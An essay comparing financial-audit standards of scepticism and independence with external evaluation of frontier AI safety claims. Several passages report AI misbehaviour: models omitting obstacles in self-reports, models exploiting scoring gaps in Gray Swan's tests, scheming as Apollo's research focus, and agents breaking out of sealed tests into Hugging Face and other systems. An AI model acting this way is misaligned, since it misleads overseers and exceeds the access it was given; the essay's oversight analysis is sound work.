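# Professional scepticism and independence standards for evaluators of AI safety claims

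## What auditors and AI evaluators do

Professional scepticism is an auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. Independence is the duty to be free of influences that bias judgement and of ties that would lead an informed outsider to suspect bias. Both duties come from financial audit, in which accountants examine the accounts prepared by a company's managers, then report to investors and lenders who cannot examine the accounts themselves.

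AI evaluators' work looks similar to auditors'. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models publish claims about their models' safety, and outside people and organisations test some of these claims. Auditors have extensive professional rules and inspectors who check that they follow them. Evaluators had little of either when developers began to let them work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026, and several evaluators have looked to audit as an example. How much they can borrow from it depends on how similar the two jobs are.

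### The assurance engagement

Accountants call the general form of this work an assurance engagement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines it as involving three parties, and a framework in the same volume extends this three-party scheme to financial audits. The responsible party answers for some state of affairs, such as a company's finances. The practitioner (in a financial audit, the auditor) gathers evidence and reports a conclusion in writing. The intended users have to make decisions that depend on that state of affairs, and they rely on the report because they cannot do the checking themselves.

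The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or a user. The responsible party can hire the practitioner and can be one of the users, but not the only one, so a report written only for it falls outside the definition. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that when a report will go to unknown readers, for instance on a website, the practitioner should accept the work only if a typical user can be identified. Otherwise, the practitioner may be unable to decide what to test the claim against.

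Those tests need criteria, the agreed benchmarks against which the practitioner judges a claim. For company accounts, the criteria are accounting standards. The IAASB shows why criteria matter with the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results for the same company. It asks that criteria be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent answers.

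Suppose a pump maker reports that its customers owed it $2 million on 31 December. The managers have a motive to overstate the figure, since a larger one makes the year's sales look better. The sales ledger comes from the same people as the claim, so the auditor writes to the customers. *AS 2310*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on such letters, requires the auditor to choose the accounts, send the requests and receive the replies directly, which lowers the chance that anyone at the company intercepts or alters them. The auditor can state the balance and ask the customer to confirm it, or leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence, though fewer customers may reply. Asking customers to reply only if they disagree gives much weaker evidence, because a customer who doesn't reply may agree or may never have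 opened the letter. The PCAOB does not accept this kind of request as sufficient evidence on its own.

Suppose the auditor writes to 40 customers. Thirty-four confirm their balances. Two report owing less than the company recorded, and the auditor has to work out whether the company has misstated its accounts, whether its internal controls have a fault, or both. Four don't answer, even after a reminder, so the auditor looks for other evidence of those debts, such as January payments that match the invoices, shipping documents and signed contracts. All of this supports the statement that the debts exist. The auditor needs separate evidence to judge whether the customers can afford to pay. After the audit, a bank can lend against the $2 million without writing to the customers itself.

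### What developers claim

In AI evaluation, the developer is the responsible party and the evaluator is the practitioner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts customers, insurers, investors and policymakers among the users, who do not all want the same information. The equivalents of accounts are system cards, which developers publish with new models, and risk reports, which set out a longer argument about the dangers of a company's models. The safety claims in these documents fall into four kinds.

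Some safety claims concern what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) places the model in the company's category CB-1, which relates to making known types of chemical and biological weapon, but not in CB-2, which relates to novel ones. Anthropic's reason is that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of CB-2.

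Other claims concern what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a finding of this kind from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. Two new models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. An evaluator could count such omissions. By contrast, the third numbered claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", is about something that nobody has observed. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports the claim with four sub-claims, about earlier models, deliberately bad training runs, the training received by the models the report covers, and the results of its alignment assessment.

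The third kind of claim is about safeguards. The Opus 5.5 card reports that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block). The value of that finding depends on how hard people looked. The last kind of claim is about the company's own procedures. The August Risk Report claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means, in effect, that Anthropic's staff have thought of the routes to disaster that matter. It also describes how the company monitors internal use of its models and reviews a model before deploying it internally. An outsider would have to examine the company to check claims of this kind, because testing the model could not settle them.

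The comparison with the pump company is weakest on criteria. Accounting standards come from outside the company that applies them, whereas CB-2 is a threshold in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. The August Risk Report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for novel weapons and one for the automation of AI research. The IAASB allows criteria developed for a particular purpose, so a company's own thresholds are not ruled out, but their reliability is a problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2, but complained that he could not tell what test score would have led to the opposite decision. If he is right, two careful evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

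Putting a number on a claim helps because the developer and its critics can then argue about the same quantity. In September Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated the speed-up in AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic could no longer be confident in its decision that Mythos 5.2 stayed under the relevant threshold. METR's estimate does not refute Anthropic's statement, because its central value is just under a doubling and it is for a different internal model, though one Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability.

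### Evaluation, review and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a result.

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, or of the organisation that runs it. Typically, researchers give the model a set of questions or scenarios and study its responses. An evaluation does not have to involve a claim by the developer. Gray Swan, a start-up, tested models in 25 scenarios to see how often they exploited gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

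Reviewers start from the developer's own report and check whether its claims are well supported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, calls this confirmation and distinguishes it from testing by independent methods. Reviewers may rerun selected tests, preferably those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. They may also check whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they may look for gaps in the reasoning from results to conclusion, such as treating a failure to find a problem as proof that none exists. The Forum acknowledges that reviews are limited because documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they work in practice.

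Accountants make a similar distinction: in an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks a measurement someone else has made, while in a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. A review resembles the first and an evaluation the second. The IAASB requires the same standard of evidence in both. For example, a practitioner who measures a factory's greenhouse gas emissions must calibrate the monitoring devices or test how others have calibrated them. An evaluator who runs tests on a model and publishes the scores does not meet that standard unless they have also validated the tests.

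Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Under their definition, audits of frontier developers also require deep access to non-public information. Such an audit would include evaluations and reviews, and would cover the whole company.

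In a statement that was online by May 2024, METR asked people not to regard it as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed to consider the findings when deciding on a release. METR's access was also inadequate, because OpenAI supplied early versions of GPT-4 but not the final version or the means to train the model further for particular tasks. The GPT-4 work did not meet the accountants' definition because it had no users other than the developer and lacked the evidence for a conclusion.

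METR's caution matches an IAASB rule that practitioners whose work is not an assurance engagement should avoid misusing the words "assurance", "audit" and "review". "Review" can mislead outsiders because in accounting it means a formal engagement on financial statements that gives less assurance than an audit. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are reviews in the everyday sense. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute judged the science of evaluation too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Evaluators and AI companies interviewed in autumn 2026 for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* still thought the science far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

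### The evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR tests models, investigates incidents and has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group associated with AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

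Governments have their own evaluators, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Commercial evaluators include Gray Swan and the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for the field, and its staff led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so part of the case for auditing AI developers comes from organisations that might do the auditing.

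### July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had also escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, documented the Hugging Face break-in (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Until then, evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of that version could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company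 with access much like an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four assessors, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but judged that they fell short of what Altman had promised.

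## How audit standards make doubt a duty

### Two frauds and what they changed

In 1892 the first edition of L. R. Dicksee's textbook *Auditing* noted that accountants disagreed about their duties when auditing a company's accounts. One reason was that courts had decided few cases about auditors. According to Chandler's *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (1996), two English Court of Appeal decisions then seemed to settle the question, one about the London and General Bank in 1895 and the other about the Kingston Cotton Mill in 1896.

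The manager of the Kingston mill exaggerated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of every year from 1890 to 1893, to make a struggling company look prosperous. Lord Justice Lopes explained how the manager misled the auditors, according to a newspaper report of the judgment in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Apart from a stock journal, the company had no book showing how much cotton or yarn was in the mill at any one time. Such a book would have been hard to keep, since spinning wasted 20 to 25% of the cotton on average.

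The court excused the auditors. In the passage reprinted in Going Concern's *The Duty of an Auditor Back in 1896*, Lopes held that an auditor owes the skill, care and caution of a reasonably careful auditor, and need not start from the conclusion that something is wrong. He wrote that the auditor "is a watchdog not a bloodhound." The auditor could assume that trusted employees were honest and rely on what they told him, provided he took reasonable care. The watchdog line is probably the best-known quotation in auditing. Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*, found that Lopes adapted it from a common expression of the time.

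Under this rule the auditor began from trust and had to investigate further only if he had grounds for suspicion. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied it in the case of a cashier who had stolen from his employer for nearly six years before anyone noticed. The auditors had not compared the bank's daily deposit slips with the cash book. The court held that they did not have to, because nothing had given them reason to doubt the cashier. The rule is weak because a competent thief gives nobody a reason to doubt him, so the auditor never has to make the check that might catch him.

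The next great failure was at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company whose president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica. Musica had invented the company's crude-drug department. According to TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays*, he first hired the auditors Price, Waterhouse & Co. in 1925 and always kept the imaginary department's records in perfect order. When the truth came out, one of the firm's men exclaimed, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business." Henselmann and Hofmann's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)* puts the fictitious stock and customer debts at more than 20% of the assets the company reported at the end of 1937.

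The auditors had more than Coster's word to rely on, according to a 1939 American Institute of Accountants paper held by the SEC Historical Society. Board minutes authorised the company to keep funds with a firm called Manning & Company, whose monthly statements, apparently forged, showed money coming in and going out. Five Canadian suppliers supposedly stored the drugs until the company sold them, and the auditors testified that these suppliers posted confirmations of the stock directly to the auditors' offices. Even a confirmation sent directly gives no protection if the person replying is part of the fraud.

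The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered hearings on 29 December 1938 and summarised a 501-page report on them in *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940). Meanwhile, accountants had changed their own procedures. Auditors had often relied on managers' statements about the quantity and condition of stock. In *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, a committee of the profession explained that an auditor could properly attend the stock-taking, watch how the staff counted, ask questions and call for test counts. Attending the count and writing to customers about what they owed became normal parts of an American audit, required whether or not the auditor suspected anyone.

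### The present definitions

ISA 200, the IAASB's standard on the overall aims of an audit, treats professional scepticism as an attitude. Its definition, given in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, a compilation by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, has three parts: "a questioning mind", alertness to conditions that may point to misstatement through error or fraud, and "a critical assessment of evidence". The American equivalent, the PCAOB's AS 1000, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), defines scepticism by the questioning mind and the critical assessment, and lists alertness as part of exercising it. AS 1000 replaced AS 1015 for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

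An auditor with a questioning mind keeps asking whether the accounts could be wrong, even when the answers are satisfactory. If a pump maker's sales jump in December, the auditor asks why without waiting for an explanation. Alertness means noticing things the auditor was not looking for, such as two managers describing the same contract differently. Critical assessment means asking whether the evidence is relevant, sufficient and from a reliable source, and weighing what contradicts management's statements as well as what supports them.

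AS 1000 also requires auditors not to be satisfied with evidence that is "less than persuasive". The PCAOB had first proposed that auditors should "not rely" on such evidence. It went back to the older wording after a commenter objected that the change would stop auditors from giving any weight to an imperfect document, even alongside better ones. Auditors may therefore use weak evidence but have to gather more evidence to make up for it.

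The PCAOB met more resistance over a requirement that auditors consider their own bias. Several commenters found it unclear, and some wanted it removed. The PCAOB defended the requirement in its release adopting the standard by listing the pressures on auditors to avoid conflict with management, finish before the company's filing deadline, earn high satisfaction ratings, keep costs down and sell the client other services. An auditor under such pressure may look only for evidence that fits management's explanation. In the same release, the PCAOB also warned against favouring an automated system's output when other information contradicts it.

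The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants requires all professional accountants, including those who prepare accounts or give tax advice, to have an "inquiring mind", a duty separate from professional scepticism. They have to consider the source, relevance and sufficiency of the information they use, and stay open to the need to look further. Professional scepticism applies to audit and other assurance work, where the accountant also has to assess evidence for somebody else's claim. The pump maker's finance director, if she is a professional accountant, must have an inquiring mind but has no duty of professional scepticism. The code's principle of integrity also requires accountants to have the strength of character to act properly once they have doubts, even under pressure to do otherwise.

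### From attitude to procedure

Because nobody can inspect an attitude, standard-setters require auditors to do what a sceptical person would do and to record it. Many of these requirements are in ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, which the IAASB revised in 2025. The revised text is available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

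Early in the audit, the partner in charge and the other key members of the team must discuss how fraud could occur at this particular company. They consider its culture, the pressures on its managers and staff, and how someone could steal its assets or falsify its accounts and hide it. At the pump maker, the team might notice that the sales director's bonus depends on annual sales and that he can change dispatch dates. They would then consider how he might move January sales into December, and plan to compare the company's dates with the hauliers' records. The discussion gets auditors to think like a cheat. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that auditors who concentrate on the risk of error can overlook the risk of fraud.

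The auditor must presume two fraud risks. The first is fraud in revenue, and the auditor works out which kinds of sales give rise to it. An auditor who decides that this presumption does not apply must record why. The second is management override, in which managers use their authority to get round the company's own controls. The auditor must treat this as a fraud risk in every audit.

Because managers may override controls, the auditor carries out certain tests. The auditor examines ledger entries and adjustments, particularly those made at the end of the period, and looks for a business reason behind unusual transactions. The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened afterwards. If the pump maker expected customers to default on $50,000 of debt and they defaulted on $300,000, its managers may have been unlucky or may be habitually optimistic. The auditor must also make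 some choices unpredictably, because managers who know which warehouse the auditor visits every year can make sure it is full.

ISA 240 also prohibits auditors from designing fraud procedures that are biased towards evidence that may corroborate management's assertions, or towards excluding evidence that may contradict them. An auditor who tested the $2 million of customer debts by picking only customers with a long record of prompt payment would break this rule. Both prohibited biases would help management, whereas the IAASB's 2025 fact sheet describes the rule as a ban on bias towards evidence that "either corroborates or contradicts" what management asserts. The standard's wording leaves auditors free to look for contradictions but does not require them to. When a commenter asked the PCAOB to require such a search, the PCAOB replied that AS 1000 was not meant to change auditors' duties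 on obtaining evidence.

A manager can usually explain any one discrepancy, but ten late dispatch notes with ten separate excuses may look suspicious together. ISA 540, the standard on accounting estimates such as expected bad debts, therefore has a "stand-back" requirement. Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor must consider all the relevant evidence, both corroborative and contradictory, and judge whether it is sufficient and whether the original risk assessment still holds. The revised ISA 240 adds a stand-back requirement for fraud.

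The last of these acts is documentation. Under ISA 230, an auditor who finds information inconsistent with the final conclusion on a significant matter must record how they dealt with the inconsistency. ISA 240 also requires a record of the team's discussion of fraud, the reasons for important judgements, and any suspected fraud with the auditor's response. The PCAOB decided against requiring a separate record of scepticism, reasoning that auditors can demonstrate it by documenting their procedures and conclusions. It did cut the time for completing the audit file from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes. A complete file still proves only that the auditor carried out the steps, and an auditor who never seriously doubted the company could produce the same one.

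### What the revised fraud standard changes

The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts. The Australian and UK standard-setters, the AUASB (2025) and the Financial Reporting Council (*ISA (UK) 240*), have issued matching standards with the same starting date. In the United States, the accountants' institute proposed an update to its own fraud standard only days before the IAASB announced its revision (Cohn, *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard*).

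The old ISA 240 allowed auditors to "accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe the contrary. That trust in paperwork was close to Lopes's trust in the company's employees. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* describes a split over removing the sentence. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that its removal would seem to give auditors a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators supported the removal and wanted the same idea taken out of ISA 200 as well. The IAASB removed the sentence from ISA 240, left ISA 200 unchanged and referred the question to its project on audit evidence.

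This deletion may have little practical effect. Auditors still have no duty to design tests specifically to find forgeries, and must investigate a document's authenticity only when something makes them doubt it. Auditors who accept a forged document can no longer cite the deleted sentence from the fraud standard in their defence, but they can still cite ISA 200.

The IAASB also removed references to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty. Some respondents wanted to keep them because they reminded auditors to set that experience aside. The IAASB thought the reminder could distract auditors from the circumstances of the current audit, which it wanted them to approach with a "fresh pair of eyes".

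Other changes add to the auditor's duties. If the company has a whistleblowing programme, the auditor must understand how it works and how managers respond to allegations. An allegation of fraud that reaches the auditor counts as suspected fraud, even if it comes from outside the company. The auditor must find out enough to understand each allegation, and can then drop it if it is "clearly inconsequential". If a matter related to fraud was among the most significant in a listed company's audit, the auditor's published report must use a subheading that identifies fraud.

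The IAASB also separated the description of auditors' responsibilities from that of an audit's limits. The old standard put both in one paragraph, which made it easier to read the limits as an excuse. Under the new text, even a properly conducted audit can miss fraud, but this does not justify settling for unpersuasive evidence.

### Neutral and presumptive doubt

An auditor with neutral doubt assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty in the people they are examining. One with presumptive doubt assumes that a claim may be wrong or biased until evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a pump maker has no dispatch note for a sale, and its warehouse manager says the driver lost it. A neutral auditor might accept this if the customer's payment arrived on time. An auditor with presumptive doubt would treat the sale as unproven until the haulier or the customer confirmed the delivery.

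The standards contain both stances, and ISA 200 keeps a remnant of the older trust.

| Provision | What the auditor must or may do | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| AS 1000, on managers | Not assume "that management is honest or dishonest" | Neutral |
| ISA 240, on choosing procedures | Avoid bias towards evidence that supports management | Neutral |
| ISA 240, on revenue | Start from "a presumption that there are risks" of fraud | Presumptive, though the auditor can rebut it |
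| ISA 240, on override of controls | Treat it as a fraud risk whatever the auditor's own assessment | Presumptive, with no exception |
| ISA 200, on documents | Accept them as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise | Trust |

Together, these provisions require auditors to stay neutral about people's honesty but presume a risk of fraud in certain parts of the accounts. These positions are consistent because a risk of fraud in revenue does not depend on anyone's bad character. ISA 240's guidance notes that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. Auditors can also truthfully tell a finance director that the tests are not an accusation, because every company gets them. Evaluators of AI models could likewise take no view on the honesty of a developer's staff, but presume a risk of error or bias whenever a model falls just short of a threshold that would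 have delayed its release.

In 2000 the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, an American review body, recommended that every audit include a phase of forensic-type work in which auditors would drop their neutrality and "presume the possibility of dishonesty" among managers, including collusion and false documents. An investor group cited the recommendation while the PCAOB was drafting AS 1000. The PCAOB declined to adopt it, saying that a presumption of dishonesty would have implications beyond scepticism, but did not specify them. The PCAOB also overstated the proposal, since presuming that managers might be dishonest is weaker than presuming that they are.

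The IAASB similarly refused to add a "suspicious mindset", or stronger words such as "challenge", to ISA 240, because it wanted to keep ordinary audits clearly distinct from forensic ones. There is a reasonable case for this restraint, since auditors depend on managers for explanations and documents, and people may say less to an auditor who treats them as suspects. The IAASB's guidance also holds that good two-way communication helps auditors identify fraud risks.

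The case for presumptive doubt is that managers supply most of the records, decide how to explain them and can often override the controls that produced them. An auditor who starts out neutral and follows this evidence may therefore drift towards management's view even when it is false. Presuming risk in revenue and in management override corrects for this in two areas where managers have both motive and opportunity to mislead. Elsewhere, correcting for it depends on the individual auditor.

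### A doubtful bank confirmation

Suppose the pump maker reports $5 million at a foreign bank, and its auditor, working under the revised ISA 240, asks the bank to confirm the balance. The finance director emails the auditor the bank's reply as a PDF. Under the US rule on direct replies, that route would already count against the reply. The bank's logo also looks different from last year's, an unfamiliar person has signed the letter, and the file's properties show that someone edited it two days after the date on the letter. ISA 240's guidance gives these last three as examples of signs that a document may not be authentic.

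The auditor now has to investigate further. The guidance suggests questioning managers, contacting the third party directly, consulting an expert or using software that checks authenticity. Asking only the finance director would achieve little, since she sent the letter. The auditor finds the bank's head office in a public register and writes there instead of using the contact details on the PDF, because after McKesson & Robbins it would be unwise to rely on an address supplied by the company.

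Meanwhile, the auditor asks how the letter reached the company. The finance director says the bank emailed it to the treasurer, but the treasurer says he has never seen it. Auditors must investigate such inconsistent answers. The finance director then complains that the questions will delay accounts due on Friday. ISA 240's guidance gives undue time pressure from managers as an example of behaviour that may indicate an attempt to conceal fraud. The partner could respond, as in that example, by bringing in more experienced staff and telling the board about the difficulty.

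The bank replies that the account holds $200,000. The auditor treats the matter as suspected fraud but leaves the courts to decide whether anyone has committed a crime. The auditor must then understand what happened, and so speaks to the chief executive and to the directors who oversee management. If the company starts an inquiry, the auditor judges whether it is adequate, which it would not be if the finance director ran it. The partner also decides what further tests the team needs and considers the effect on earlier audits, because last year's bank letter may have arrived the same way.

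If the investigation confirms the fraud, the $4.8 million gap is probably material by size alone. A much smaller sum could also be material, because ISA 240's guidance ordinarily treats even a minor fraud by senior managers as material. The auditor must work out which controls failed and reconsider the evidence already collected, including anything that relied on what the finance director said. The auditor might also need to recheck the customers' replies if the finance director could have arranged for accomplices to send them.

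Because the suspect is a senior manager, the auditor must tell the directors who oversee management and discuss with them what work is still necessary. The auditor must also check whether the law requires a report to an outside authority. If the accounts remain materially wrong, or the auditor cannot get enough evidence to tell whether they are, the auditor must decide how this affects the published opinion. In exceptional circumstances, the auditor may have to consider resigning. Throughout, the team must record in the audit file what it found, what it did and why.

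Suppose that the finance director had an accomplice at the bank's head office, who wrote back to confirm the $5 million. The auditor would then have a direct reply from the right address, but also an odd-looking PDF and two conflicting stories. A persistent auditor might still ask to see payments moving through the account, while another might accept the bank's letter, attribute the discrepancies to confusion and sign the audit report. The IAASB acknowledges in its guidance that collusion can make false evidence seem persuasive even to an auditor who has followed the rules.

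## Whether auditors are sceptical in practice

Researchers have mostly studied auditors' scepticism by giving practising auditors an invented case and comparing their answers, but they disagree about which answers show scepticism. Nolder and Kadous (2018) point out in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* that some researchers count an auditor as more sceptical if she rates the risk of misstatement higher or asks for more evidence, which is not quite how regulators and practitioners use the word. An auditor who suspects everything would score very high on such a measure, whether or not her suspicions were correct.

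### Judgement and action

In 2009 the accounting researcher Mark Nelson published a model that much of the later work uses. It separates sceptical judgement, which is the auditor's belief that something may be wrong, from sceptical action, which is what the auditor does about it. Nelson traced both to the auditor's traits, knowledge and incentives, as well as to the evidence.

Suppose an assistant on the pump maker's audit sees sales jump in December and suspects that the company has recorded some of January's sales early. That suspicion is a sceptical judgement. Her temperament (a trait) and having seen the same trick at another company (knowledge) may both have contributed to it. If she asks the hauliers for their delivery records, she also takes sceptical action. But she may not ask, because the budget for sales testing has run out and the finance director is already annoyed with her.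 These incentives can stop her acting on a doubt she still holds.

There is some evidence that auditors hold back in this way. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* reports that auditors were less sceptical in their actions than in their judgements, and that the two were more closely linked among auditors with a stronger commitment to their profession. Auditors who identified more with the client also made less sceptical judgements. The right remedy depends on whether auditors lack sceptical judgement or fail to act on it, because teaching the assistant more about revenue fraud will not help if she already suspects it and is afraid to ask.

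An auditor could reasonably fear that scepticism will upset the client. *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, cites a survey in which clients became unhappier the more sceptical the auditor was. Another survey found that auditors may not take sceptical action because they feel intimidated or worry about how the client will react.

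### Hurtt's scale

The best-known attempt to measure scepticism as a trait is a questionnaire that Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Hurtt drew on philosophy, auditing standards and earlier research to identify six characteristics of a sceptic. Three concern how people examine evidence: a questioning mind, suspension of judgement and a search for knowledge. The fourth, interpersonal understanding, means understanding the motives and integrity of the people who supply the evidence. The last two, self-confidence and self-determination, concern whether people will act on what they find and decide for themselves when they have enough evidence.

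The questionnaire has 30 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 6. One statement, "I often accept other peoples’ explanations without further thought", is scored in reverse, so strong disagreement earns a high mark. The marks add up to a score between 30 and 180.

Hurtt tested the scale on students and professionals. According to Quadackers, the items were adequately consistent with one another, and people who took the test twice got similar enough scores. These checks show that the scale measures something stable, but early results on whether what it measures is useful in an audit were mixed. Hurtt and colleagues found that auditors with high scores detected more of the contradictions in a set of working papers but fewer of the mechanical errors. In another experiment, internal auditors with high scores wanted a wider search for evidence than low scorers did when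 there were signs of fraud, though fraud training narrowed the gap somewhat.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the six characteristics. *An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India* (2022) uses three dimensions instead of six. An Arabic version, given to 585 business students in Qatar, produced seven groups of items, only three of which matched Hurtt's design well. In a test of a shortened, 16-item version, the score affected how students searched for evidence but had only a marginal effect among working auditors. Overall, the research shows no strong or consistent link between scores on scepticism scales and what people do in an audit.

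After the PCAOB raised concerns about scepticism, some international audit firms began telling junior staff their scores on a trait scepticism questionnaire during training and urging low scorers to be more sceptical. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, by Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, tested this practice. Participants filled in the questionnaire and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply did not match the company's records. The firms' method increased sceptical action and improved judgement. However, the cases came only a week after the questionnaire, and participants did not face the budget and client pressures of a real audit.

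### Testing neutral against presumptive doubt

Hurtt's scale fits the neutral stance in the standards, because someone can score highly on it without thinking badly of anyone. *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) compared it with a measure of presumptive doubt, made by reversing a scale that the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1967 to measure trust in other people. Rotter's scale has 25 statements, such as "most salesmen are honest in describing their products", and a person who disagrees with that statement scores as less trusting.

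The participants were 96 auditors at one of the Big Four firms in the Netherlands, ranging from seniors to partners. The control environment, which is the way a company's managers run it, including how seriously they take its internal controls, was riskier in some cases than in others. The distrust scale predicted the auditors' sceptical judgements and decisions better than Hurtt's scale, particularly where the risk was higher. Since auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher, the three researchers concluded that presumptive doubt is an appropriate stance for auditors.

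Quadackers's dissertation used both scales and two others on a larger sample of 376 auditors from the Big Four. In the experiment, each auditor read about MAEdic, a company whose gross margin had risen unexpectedly by a material amount. The chief financial officer attributed the rise to a change in the mix of products sold, an explanation that involves no error in the accounts.

One version of the case described a well-run company. Its managers were cautious, followed their control procedures strictly and paid directors a fixed salary with a bonus of about 20%. In the other version, the managers regarded their accountants as bean counters, relaxed the controls when they slowed the work, and paid directors a small salary plus a bonus based on their department's profit. The auditors rated control risk higher for the badly run company, at an average of 6.63 on a nine-point scale, compared with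 4.76 for the well-run one.

They then answered questions that yielded six measures of scepticism:

- how likely it was that the officer's explanation accounted for more than 85% of the increase
- how likely fraud was
- how many other explanations the auditor could think of
- how many of those involved an error in the accounts
- how much probability the auditor gave to the error explanations in total
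- how many hours the auditor would budget for the work, given that last year's took 100

Distrust of other people was again the best predictor overall. Earlier trust scales had performed less well. In one earlier study, a scale measuring trust in the client was statistically significant in only two of 18 tests, both in cases where the client had an incentive to overstate sales.

These findings support presumptive doubt less strongly than they seem to. The MAEdic case had no hidden answer for the auditors to find, so the six measures cannot show whether the more suspicious auditors were also more accurate. It is not very surprising that people who distrust salesmen also distrust a chief financial officer. A link between personality and suspicion also does not show what would happen if a firm told all its auditors to presume that managers might be lying. To learn that, researchers would have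 to give auditors different instructions and count the errors they caught and the false alarms they raised.

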